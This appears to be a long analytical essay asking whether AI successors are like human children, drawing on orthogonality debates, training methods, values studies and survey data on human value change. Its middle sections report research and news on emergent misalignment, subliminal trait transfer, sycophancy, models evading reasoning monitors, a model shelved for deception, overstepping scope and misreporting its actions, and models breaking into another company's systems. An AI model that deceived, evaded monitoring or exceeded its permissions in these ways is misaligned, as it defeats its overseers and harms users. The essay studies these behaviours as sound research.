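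Five-letter strings show why we can't judge how likely an outcome is from the number of possibilities alone. There are 26^5, or 11,881,376, such strings, and even a generous list of English words has only about 13,000 with five letters. Someone who hits keys at random will produce a word about once in 900 tries, while someone who writes down a word from memory will produce one nearly every time. Someone who copies "house" and gets a letter wrong may write "hovse", which isn't a word but is far closer to English than a random string. All three people face the same number of possible strings, but their results differ because they choose the letters in different ways.

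Human children also come from an enormous space of possibilities. A human genome is about three billion letters long, with four possible letters at each position, so the number of possible sequences of that length has about 1.8 billion digits. Almost none of them would produce a living thing, let alone one that loves its mother. This doesn't worry parents, because a child's genome is copied in pieces from theirs, with a few dozen new mutations. The size of the space therefore doesn't by itself show that AI successors will be alien, since the same argument would show that children will be.

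*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the slide from "unfriendly AI is possible" to "unfriendly AI is almost certain". It quotes Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asking why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason. Miles is right that we need a reason, but there are some candidates. Nearly all developers want AI that is compatible with human life, and most of them will build it if it is about as easy to build as other AI. There is also no neutral way to draw a goal at random. Counting sand gets a lot of weight if we favor goals that a programmer can state briefly, but almost none if we favor goals that customers will pay for.

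Developers may intend to give an AI good values and still get them slightly wrong, like someone miscopying a word. How bad that would be depends on whether value is as fragile as Yudkowsky believes. But this worry is different from the worry that an AI's goals will be random, and it calls for different evidence.

Selection could also shape the goals of AI systems after they exist. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post, grants that strange minds are possible but argues that competition would favour agents whose goals lead them to become more intelligent, keep their options open and learn more about the world. If so, the process would favour a narrow range of goals, but the result would be neither paperclip-making nor human morality. The process that produces children is reassuring because it is narrow and also starts from human parents, so Hanson can't rely on narrowness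 alone.

The thesis still removes one reason not to worry. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the modest claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. If agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, we shouldn't be extremely confident in advance that a particular system won't.

### What kind of process produces a language model?

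In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models because they learn from human writing. A model writes by choosing plausible continuations of a text, and what is plausible depends on human authors' values as well as their knowledge. If asked to design an efficient paperclip factory, it won't propose human flesh as a raw material, because hardly anything in its training text would lead to that suggestion. Human values are part of how the model chooses each next step, and it has no separate goal that someone could replace.

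This is a good reason to expect language models to be more like us than a random mind would be. But Heylighen goes too far when he puts the probability of the flesh-eating factory at zero, because models also learn from crime novels and propaganda, which teach them how a swindler would continue a story as well as how a decent person would.

Heylighen's second argument is that a machine with a single fixed goal couldn't be very intelligent. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible 500-word answers, and no computer could rank them all. He says people and language models cope because their many values direct them to what is relevant. But chess programs can't examine every possible game either, and they beat every human player while aiming only to win. They learn or are given rules of thumb about which moves are promising. Heylighen would answer that the real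 world is far more open than chess. That is true, but a paperclip maximiser could learn rules of thumb about the world for the same reason that Yudkowsky's paid paperclip makers would.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also doubts that training will produce wildly wrong goals. In one familiar example of training gone wrong, a simple game-playing agent collects keys and ignores the chests they are meant to open. Any current language model could explain why that is a mistake. But as Dung's ethics professor illustrates, being able to explain a mistake isn't the same as caring about avoiding it. Still, the paper is right that no known failure comes close to accidentally training a machine that sets out to disempower humanity.

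On the other side, *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) notes that models have become much more capable in three years, yet they still invent facts, use tools unsafely, and tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy). Invented facts are weak evidence about a model's goals. Sycophancy is better evidence that greater ability doesn't by itself improve a system's motives, though flattery is a very human failing and much less strange than a goal like counting sand.

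Companies also train their models by reinforcement learning, in which a system gets better at whatever earns it reward. Dung thinks this comes close to making the thesis true in practice, because developers can reward almost anything. Game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, when that earned more reward than playing properly. Dung leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce the broad competence of a superintelligence.

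A commenter on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* gives a reason to doubt the thesis. Rewarding an agent only for beating the video game Minecraft fails in practice, because the agent almost never gets far enough to earn the reward. Trainers do better if they also reward exploring and gathering resources along the way, but the resulting agent pursues exploring and gathering. Evolution similarly gave animals hunger and a dislike of bitter berries instead of a wish to spread their genes. If broad competence generally has to develop this way, a successor's values will depend partly on what its makers had to reward to make it capable, and may not be the ones anyone intended.

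## What do AI systems inherit from people?

A company that wants an AI system to answer customers' complaints will reward it for being polite and sensible, much as it would reward a human clerk. Hanson expects such demands to shape AI successors in general. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he argued that AIs would be "designed and evolved to think and act roughly like humans" because they would have to fit into social roles made for people. The firms that make AIs and the customers who use them would more or less choose the values implicit in the AIs' actions, and would watch for mistakes because they would suffer most of the harm. Hanson granted that an AI might act strangely in unusual situations, or deceive people when it could get away with it. He answered that humans do that too, which is why we test for deception and watch more closely when circumstances change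 fast.

If Hanson is right, working in a human economy could give AI successors some of the human-like values that children get from evolved human nature. Carlsmith finds this part of Hanson's case "under-argued". He thinks Hanson infers too quickly that AIs will have values relevantly like human ones because people will train them to fit into the human economy. Employers pay for work, and a clerk who despises the customers can still write them kind letters. To judge whether AIs that do good work will also share human values, we need to know how developers make these systems.

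### How training passes things on

A language model begins as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. Developers train it on human writing. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and a procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts each parameter to make the actual next word more probable. After trillions of words, the model has become a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly.

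All later training builds on the base model, as a child's upbringing builds on genes, but what the base model contains is closer to culture. A child already feels hunger, fear and attachment when she learns her family's customs. A base model learns how people write about these feelings, and may or may not acquire anything like them. It also learns from millions of strangers, whereas a child learns mainly from parents who love her.

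Many developers then train the base model towards a particular character, using examples that fit a written description. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants Claude to have, which includes being exceptionally helpful, honest, thoughtful and caring about the world. It explains that Anthropic mostly guides Claude by cultivating good values and judgment, rather than by setting clear rules. This stage of training is the most like upbringing, and in one way it is more thorough. The effect of a parent's lecture depends on the child's mood and her opinion of the parent, whereas a training step changes the model's parameters directly. Patel made this point to Carlsmith in a podcast interview, *Joe Carlsmith — Preventing an AI takeover*.

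Developers also use rewards to train language models. Human judges compare two answers to the same question, and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. An AI judge with a list of principles can replace the human judges. Parents use praise and punishment in much the same way, and both methods can teach the learner to hide mistakes, as when a child who wants praise hides a broken vase.

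Developers also train models on other models' output. In this process, called distillation, a strong model writes solutions, code or reasoning, and a second model learns to imitate them. In some respects this is more like genetic inheritance than like an apprentice copying a master, because the second model can acquire traits that nobody can find in the material it copied.

### The values that models express

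Anthropic says it can't be certain that a model will stick to its preferred values even after all this training, so its researchers studied the values Claude shows in ordinary use. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgment and not only facts. A Claude model then labelled the values in Claude's replies. For example, advising a user to reshape a job that didn't suit her counted as valuing personal agency. Human reviewers found the labels accurate 98.8 percent of the time.

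The resulting list had 3,307 values. Claude expressed helpfulness in 23.4 percent of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9 percent and transparency in 17.4 percent. The most common value among users was authenticity, at 3.8 percent. Part of that gap comes from the method, which counted users' values only when they stated them but counted Claude's even when its advice merely implied them. Every value in two standard psychological lists of human values seemed to have some equivalent among the 3,307. So the inheritance is wide, but Claude's most frequent values are those of someone at work, which would be odd priorities for a person to have all the time.

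When users expressed values, Claude mostly went along with them. It strongly resisted in 3.0 percent of conversations, typically when someone asked for harmful material and endorsed rule-breaking or moral nihilism. In about a fifth of the supportive exchanges in which a user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is tact or sycophancy. If it is sycophancy, some of the values they measured are the users' rather than Claude's. They also acknowledge that nobody can fully determine underlying values from conversations, and that using a Claude model to identify Claude's values may overcount helpfulness.

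A list of values doesn't tell us whether a model's choices fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that this formula matched the models' choices as closely as possible:

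P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model should pick each outcome half the time. If they differ by 1 and the variances sum to 1, it should pick the better outcome 84 percent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced cycles in less than 1 percent. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. The utilities of larger models were also more alike, perhaps because developers train them on much the same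 text.

An AI's preferences can be coherent and still be bad. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's. Most larger models, however, rated outcomes lower if they gave AIs coercive power. They also tended to give low ratings to futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed, although the researchers had no evidence that current models actively resist such changes.

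I put little weight on the exact exchange rates, which come from curves fitted to one-letter answers about imaginary outcomes. Most people would refuse to say how many Americans are worth one Japanese person, but the models had no option to decline, so the test would produce a number anyway. The lack of cycles in their preferences is stronger evidence, and it counts against the idea that models merely repeat disconnected opinions.

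In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 World Values Survey participants. They scored both groups on ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including power, tradition and benevolence. The table gives distances from the average human profile.

| Person or model | Distance from the human average |
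|---|---|
| Average person | 0.527 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 |
| Open-source models, average | 0.752 |
| Closed-source models, average | 0.984 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 |

Most of the leading models came closest to the rarest of five human types, people who score high on stimulation, power and self-direction and who make up about a tenth of those surveyed. This hardly matches the dutiful, professional character described in *Values in the Wild*. The studies covered different models, but I suspect the results differ more because answering a questionnaire is unlike helping someone with a letter. Huang and colleagues had warned that a model's score for "valuing hedonism", on a scale made for people, probably means little.

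One result from the survey comparison supports Hanson's case. Zhang and colleagues varied the situation they described to the models, adding pressure from poverty, social norms, danger or rank. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed easily, while scores for benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) hardly changed. If that holds outside questionnaires, the values we would most want successors to share are among the more stable ones.

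### Does human-like behaviour show human-like values?

Carlsmith defines a model's values as the criteria that determine which plans it pursues. In the interview with Patel, he argued that a model's statements are weak evidence about those criteria, because developers can train it to produce nearly any statement they want to hear. Patel replied that something similar works on children. He said that parents punish a child for saying things that go against the family's culture, and over the years the child comes to resemble the parents.

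Carlsmith suggested reversing the roles and imagining that you wake up to find Nazi children training you to be a good Nazi butler. You can read their instructions and understand exactly what they value without sharing those values. If they stage an obviously fake chance to defect to the Allies, you will turn it down, and they will learn nothing about what you would do with a real one.

Patel objected that this adult starts out cleverer than his trainers and already opposed to them. He said a model is more like a toddler who knows nothing and grows up during training, and a toddler whom Nazis bullied for years might well become a Nazi. He also compared the model to a child in a religious family who goes to church willingly because she already accepts some of what she hears there. Carlsmith agreed that training could go that way. He said much of his hope is that no AI will ever be sophisticated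 and secretly at odds with its makers while it is still in training.

Patel seems right about how models start, but that doesn't solve the problem of testing them. Developers can't give an AI a real opportunity to seize power, see what happens and then correct it. They have to test it in milder situations and hope that the results carry over. Employers can't run the decisive test on a new cashier either, but the cashier almost certainly has the feelings that people everywhere share, so employers can learn a lot from a few months of honest work. The same work from a model is weaker evidence, because we can't assume that those feelings produced it.

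None of this shows that the models' values are alien. Hanson could add that people rarely inspect each other's motives anyway, since he thinks law and social disapproval restrain us far more than altruism does. But that is a reason to rely on law, and it doesn't support the claim that AIs will be like us inside.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, give some idea of how easily what a model has inherited can be changed. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time.

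Its answers to harmless questions unrelated to programming also changed. It sometimes asserted that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave violent advice. On a selected set of questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful in ways its developers hadn't intended. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

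The most informative results come from the control experiments, in which neither secure code nor the same insecure code had this effect when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the code, and treats secretly giving bad code to a trusting user as something a malicious character would do. On this reading, the model learned from human writing that people who do one kind of harm often do others, and generalised from the code to a whole character.

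That knowledge would come from people, but it makes the model fragile in a way that people are not. A teenager who spends a summer selling shoddy phone covers may become a little more cynical, but he won't start praising Hitler. He also has feelings that the job didn't give him and can't easily take away, whereas the model got its good manners from adjustments to its parameters, and the same process can overwrite them.

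The effect varies across questions and is stronger when a question's format resembles that of the training examples. It also occurs in base models that have had no character training, so character training can't be the whole cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the explanation as unsettled, since researchers have supported rival accounts with different models and data. It also notes that training on insecure code tends to produce control-seeking and privacy violations, while training on incorrect advice produces harmful recommendations.

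### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found that a model can inherit a preference from another model's output even when the output never mentions it, which they call subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out anything that wasn't a plain list and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards.

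The researchers then used a teacher model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911, from the number sequences it generated, but a student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 10 percent of the time, roughly ten times the rate in the controls. When the student was instead trained on the teacher's reasoning about school mathematics problems, filtered to keep only correct and harmless-looking work, it gave misaligned answers about 8 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for controls.

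Traits passed only between models with the same or a closely matched starting network. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this, and the idea is easiest to see when the student minimises squared error. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and one small training step shifts the teacher's parameters by a vector d. The teacher's outputs then shift by about Jd, where J is the matrix describing how outputs respond to small changes in parameters. Learning to match those outputs shifts the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJd. The inner product of JᵀJd with d is |Jd|², which is never negative, so the student moves in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the training material is about. The argument fails if the student starts from a different network, because its J is then different.

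This transfer resembles heredity because it requires the teacher and student models to share a starting point. Unlike genetic inheritance, it passes on acquired traits. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles he built through work, but the student acquired a preference for owls that the teacher had only because of an instruction.

Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied small models whose parameters anyone can download. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computation by freezing the original parameters and training a small add-on, whose size depends on a number called its rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on context. One student model's training examples all opened with a line identifying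 the model as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. The student named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4 percent of the time with that line in place and 12.9 percent without it, not much above the original 8.9 percent.

The theorem doesn't contradict these results, since it gives the direction of one small step and not how much of a trait will be passed on. Nief and colleagues couldn't examine OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, where the first experiments found the effect most reliably, because the company doesn't publish its method. For now, subliminal learning looks real but fragile. Developers who train a successor on its predecessor's output still have reason to check the predecessor as well as the output.

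### From one version to the next

Developers now replace their models every few months, so we can compare successive versions as we might compare siblings. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) sampled 309,815 conversations, drawn equally from three Claude models and 20 languages, and reduced the values Claude expressed to four scales. On the scale from deference to caution, Opus 4.6 was 0.09 standard deviations towards deference, and the next version, Opus 4.7, was 0.24 towards caution. The gap of 0.33 is comparable to about two centimetres in men's height. Claude was also warmer in Hindi and Arabic and more rigorous in English and Russian, and Anthropic says it did not deliberately choose some of this variation. The Decoder points out that the scales capture only about 15 percent of the variation left after controlling for what users asked and valued, and that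 another Claude model assigned the labels.

Models that differ slightly in manner can differ greatly in their decisions. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), researchers had different versions of a model review the same scientific papers and told them that about 30 percent of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 92 percent, while the later Opus 5.5 favoured accepting 12 percent. A developer who switched from one of these models to the other as a judge in training might reward quite different work, even with the same instructions.

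Even a model that keeps the same name may not keep behaving the same way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same access point, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Developers can evidently make a model's values more consistent without making them more like people's. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, each model's answers clustered more tightly in later generations, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5 in 2025, but the centre of the cluster kept moving, and not reliably towards people's answers. Fine-tuning to follow instructions shifted the Qwen models almost straight towards the human average, but shifted early Llama models in a rather different direction.

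### What developers can do that parents can't

OpenAI's models of September 2026 show both how models change between versions and what a developer can do about it. GPT-6 Astra seemed to improve on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks. But OpenAI also found that models of this class could evade the systems that monitor their written reasoning when testers told them to try.

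According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within the scope it had been given and one of reporting its own actions. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, spoke of high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the request without checking back.

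Developers can put a model through thousands of simulated working days, count its lies, and decide to release a later model instead, which parents can't do with a child. Developers can also go back to an earlier copy and train it differently. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations that the training hadn't covered. They could also estimate a model's preferences from its internal activity, without waiting for it to choose. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity before a narrow fine-tuning to predict how well it would behave on each question afterwards.

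This is a difference in people's favour, and critics of the generational comparison tend to overlook it. It also fits Hanson's prediction that large organisations will test their AIs in detail, because testing is cheap and failures are embarrassing. But the case is also a warning for Hanson, because market demand can favour the skills that make a bad motive more dangerous, even while it favours good behaviour. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that people expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Customers will pay well for that ability, and the model overstepped in exactly this kind of work.

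A developer can also fail to contain a model it hasn't released. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never released one of the models that played a key role in the attack. OpenAI deactivated that model afterwards.

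## Does it matter that human values change slowly?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once told Hanson that, for him, the key factor is the rate of change. He said people would accept each generation differing from the last by 1 percent, even though the differences would eventually add up to a very different world. An abrupt takeover, like an alien invasion, would worry them much more, partly because they would have less chance to influence whatever replaced them. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases this debate and two others between Hanson and people who worry about AI.

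The difference in pace is one of degree, so it makes the comparison with children unfair only if it is large enough to change what people should do. To judge that, we need to know how fast human values change, which several large surveys have tracked for decades.

### Forty years of answers

The World Values Survey has put many of the same questions to people around the world since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries to see whether countries' values were becoming more alike. They scaled the answers to 40 questions about values from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured how widely the averages spread in each round of the survey. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. Between the first round and the last, it grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 percent on whether euthanasia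 is, and 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience.

Australians and Pakistanis moved further apart in their views on obedience and divorce. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 percent in the country's first survey to 18 percent in the most recent one, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 percent. Australians' average acceptance of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74, while Pakistanis' rose only from 0.10 to 0.15.

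An elderly Australian would have noticed the change. But the gap between Australia and Pakistan on divorce is now 0.59, about twice as large as Australia's own shift since the first survey. People already live alongside contemporaries whose values differ from theirs by more than their own country's values have shifted in decades.

### Changing minds or changing people

A country's average opinion can shift because people change their minds, or because young people with different views replace old people who die. Sociologists call the second process cohort replacement. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared the two in the United States. They used data from the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of adults between 2006 and 2014, each group three times over four years. Their 183 items covered politics, race, religion,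 family life and habits such as meeting friends in bars.

Someone who gives a new answer may have adopted a new view, which should then last. Or she may have a settled view and have strayed from it for a day because of a news story or a misheard question. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's answers in the three interviews, Kiley and Vaisey predict the third like this:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here α is a constant, β measures how consistent people are, and φ is the share of the weight given to the second answer, with the rest going to the first. If changes last, φ moves towards 1, because the second answer makes the first redundant. If people have settled views, φ is 0.5, because both answers are equally good evidence of the same opinion.

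For most items φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. For example, when asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had merely wavered, about 129 would have given the new answer again in the third interview. Instead 147 did, which is evidence of lasting change in about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample. The share was similarly low for most items and never above 5 percent, and 75 items showed no sign of lasting change. On the minority of items where age made a difference, the people still changing were usually the younger ones.

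The method misses a shift that moves everybody equally, because α absorbs it, and random errors in people's answers make views look more settled than they are. Four years is also a short time. If 1 percent of people changed their minds on a question every two years, nearly a fifth would have done so after forty years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six panels that ran much longer, and points to growing evidence that people's attitudes change after major life transitions.

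But the main finding has held up fairly well. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied a different method to more than 500 questions and found even stronger evidence that most answers reflect views people settled before adulthood. According to a later paper, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, the field has generally concluded that rates of lasting change in adults are low.

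Human values change largely as older people die and younger people replace them, so the pace depends on how quickly people die. In 1972 more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. When values change this way, old people keep most of their convictions, lose their majority gradually, and have decades to argue with the people who will outvote them.

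### A fast change

Attitudes to same-sex marriage in the United States changed much faster. The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes* cites Pew Research Center polls in which support rose from 34 percent in 2003 to 49 percent in 2013, while opposition fell from 56 to 44 percent.

A rough calculation shows why deaths alone can't explain this. Suppose that young people replace a fifth of adults over the ten years, which is a generous estimate, and that support for same-sex marriage is 20 percent among those who die and 60 percent among those who replace them. Support then rises by a fifth of 40 points, or 8 points. The actual rise was 15 points, so many people must have changed their minds. Kiley and Vaisey also found signs of this. All six of their items about gay rights showed lasting change in individuals, at a time when leading politicians were publicly changing their positions.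 Support for legal marijuana also rose in those years, but mostly through cohort replacement.

In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld calls cohort replacement, in which younger generations take the place of older ones, inherently slow. He says that views on same-sex marriage changed unusually fast, since American attitudes are generally stable. According to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do*, cohort replacement and individuals changing their minds reinforced each other. In the late 1980s most Americans thought that gay sex was immoral and should be illegal, but when the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage in 2015 there was little protest.

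Even this change took most of a working life, and it concerned only one set of norms. Many people who changed their minds already admired marriage and family loyalty, and came to think gay couples could have both. A person can revise one conviction in a decade while the rest of her outlook stays the same. No survey has found a whole population changing most of its values within ten years.

### Hanson on why change won't stay slow

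Robin Hanson doesn't dispute that human values have usually changed slowly, but he thinks the slowness is temporary. He explained why in a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon about the dangers of advanced AI. Over the long run, he wrote, human capacity has grown, the growth has sped up in a few big jumps, and values have changed faster when capacity grew faster. Because human lives haven't become shorter to compensate, each lifetime contains more change than the one before, and old people increasingly share the world with younger people who are more powerful and care about other things.

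He concluded that "accelerating rates of change increase intergenerational conflicts", whether the descendants are biological or machines. To support this, he quoted Muehlhauser and Salamon's warning about machines that could do everything better than people, which still made sense when he replaced "machines" and "AI" with "descendants".

Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to slow down until someone knew how to build AI with stable and desirable goals. Hanson called this "value totalitarianism", because it would require a central power to control in detail everything that shapes values. He compared it to raising children to be so committed to certain teachings that they could never question them. But he admitted that it should be considered among the possible responses.

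A reader of the 2012 comment objected that some changes would break with past trends rather than speed them up. Speeding up the trends in the surveys would produce Australians who care even less about obedience, but not obviously minds that want to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computer hardware. The objection is fair, since speed alone can't produce such minds. Values would also have to be able to change a great deal from where they began, and Hanson thinks they can.

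In 2023 he used this view to argue that people should expect "unaligned" descendants even if nobody builds AI. His argument has three assumptions:

1. Human culture is very plastic.
2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
3. Those rates will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If all three are true, human descendants will soon have very different values. Some of them will be alive while we are, and they will be more powerful than us. In Quillette, Hanson described a related fear, that people now living might see changes that would otherwise have taken thousands of years. He wrote that anyone who dislikes where change in general might lead could propose a central power to control it, but that AI wouldn't be the fundamental problem.

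The survey data only partly support the second assumption. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout the forty years, as we should expect if economic growth shapes values. But on the seven questions where countries diverged most, the averages for Asia hardly changed, although several Asian economies grew much faster than any Western one. An average for a continent can hide changes in opposite directions, but an economy can evidently double several times while people's views on divorce and obedience stay roughly the same.

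### Does the argument work without AI?

Hanson pointed out that, over the last 100,000 years, civilisation has made gains on many mental tasks comparable to the gap between mice and humans. Chalmers objected that Hanson "ignores the crucial temporal element". He saw no argument that a few centuries could bring gains as large, and had calculated that rising IQ scores would add only 90 points in 300 years.

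By Hanson's growth figures, over the last 100,000 years the economy doubled roughly once among foragers, five times among farmers, a few times in early industry, and about seven times in the past century. If it keeps doubling every 15 years, as it does now, it will double 20 times in the next 300 years. Measured in doublings, the speed-up that Chalmers doubted has already happened.

The two men are measuring different things, though. Doublings track the size of a population or an economy, while IQ points track how well one person reasons, and neither directly measures how much values have changed. If values do follow the economy, then even without AI, people 300 years from now may differ from us as much as we differ from the people of 100,000 years ago, though nobody alive today would meet those future people.

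Today's generation would share the world with such strange descendants only if the third assumption is also true, and it is hard to see how it could be without artificial minds. A person takes about twenty years to grow up and train, so a human workforce can't double every few months. Hanson's ems could multiply that quickly, but they are emulated brains, so they would be successors too, though more human than a language model. Without either kind of machine, human values could still drift very far, but probably at roughly the pace in the surveys.

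### Thirty years at four speeds

The same figures show how much change fits into one adult life. If the economy doubles every T years, an adult life of L years contains L/T doublings. In the table, L is 30 years, and T is three months for the further jump that Hanson thinks possible.

| Era | Doubling time | Doublings in 30 years | Total growth in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 100,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.02 percent |
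| Farming | 1,000 years | 0.03 | 2 percent |
| Industry | 15 years | 2 | fourfold |
| Possible next era | 3 months | 120 | about 10³⁶-fold |

Foragers could reasonably believe that the world never changed, and so could most farmers, who saw plagues and wars but little growth. The pace of growth that feels normal today is 67 times that of the farming era, and a possible next step would multiply it by another 60. This is good evidence for Hanson's claim that slow change is not a permanent feature of human life, and against treating two doublings per lifetime as a natural limit on growth.

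The last row isn't a forecast, because no economy could grow by a factor of 10³⁶. A boom at that speed would have to end within a few years. But five years would be enough for 20 doublings, which would take three centuries at the present pace, by Hanson's figures.

Doublings that look equal also differ in how much people can do about them, because faster ones leave less time to respond. Someone who lives through two doublings in her lifetime can learn new skills, argue with her children, vote against changes she dislikes and sometimes win. According to Lantz, Aaronson imagined Plato arriving in the present and thought that our world might look ordinary to him after a decade. At a doubling every three months, that decade would contain 40 more doublings, and the world Plato was getting used to would no longer exist. A two-year lawsuit would span eight doublings, and raising a child to eighteen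 would span 72.

### Whose clock?

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) responds to people who say that AI differs from other descendants because it might change faster. He answers that human culture should also change values fairly fast, and that he is not sure why he "should care about clock time". He thinks what matters is how quickly things happen relative to the experience of "key creatures".

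To see why this is attractive, imagine a successor that thinks sixty times as fast as a person. It gets thirty years of experience in half a year, and at the new pace that half year contains two doublings, as many as an adult life contains today. L and T have both shrunk by a factor of sixty, so L/T is unchanged. If values change by the same amount with each doubling, the successor will find the next generation about as puzzling as we find ours.

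A human neighbour lives through the same events, but her brain still runs at the old speed. T has shrunk for her and L hasn't, so she faces 120 doublings instead of two. Hanson's claim therefore holds for how successors deal with one another, but not for how they deal with people, unless people also speed up, for example by becoming ems.

Hanson's answer depends on who the "key creatures" are. In Lantz's paraphrase of another debate, Hanson said that change wouldn't happen faster than we can adapt, and the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asked him who "we" were. Hanson replied that he meant whoever the dominant actors in the economy were. By that definition, his prediction could come true even if no human had kept up with the changes for years.

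Hanson's other arguments suggest that he should care about this. In the 2012 comment, he says that faster change causes conflict because lifespans, which are fixed in clock time, don't shrink along with it. *When Is “Soon”?*, his rejoinder to Chalmers, gives a sensible rule: compare the speed of a process with the speed of whatever else matters. If you have cancer, he wrote, you need to know whether it will kill you before researchers find a cure or before your children have grown up. You might not mind the disease going ten times faster than you expected if everything else went a hundred times faster. Human learning, child-rearing and ageing are among the things that won't go faster, so by Hanson's rule people should care a good deal about a boom that runs sixty times as fast as the present economy.

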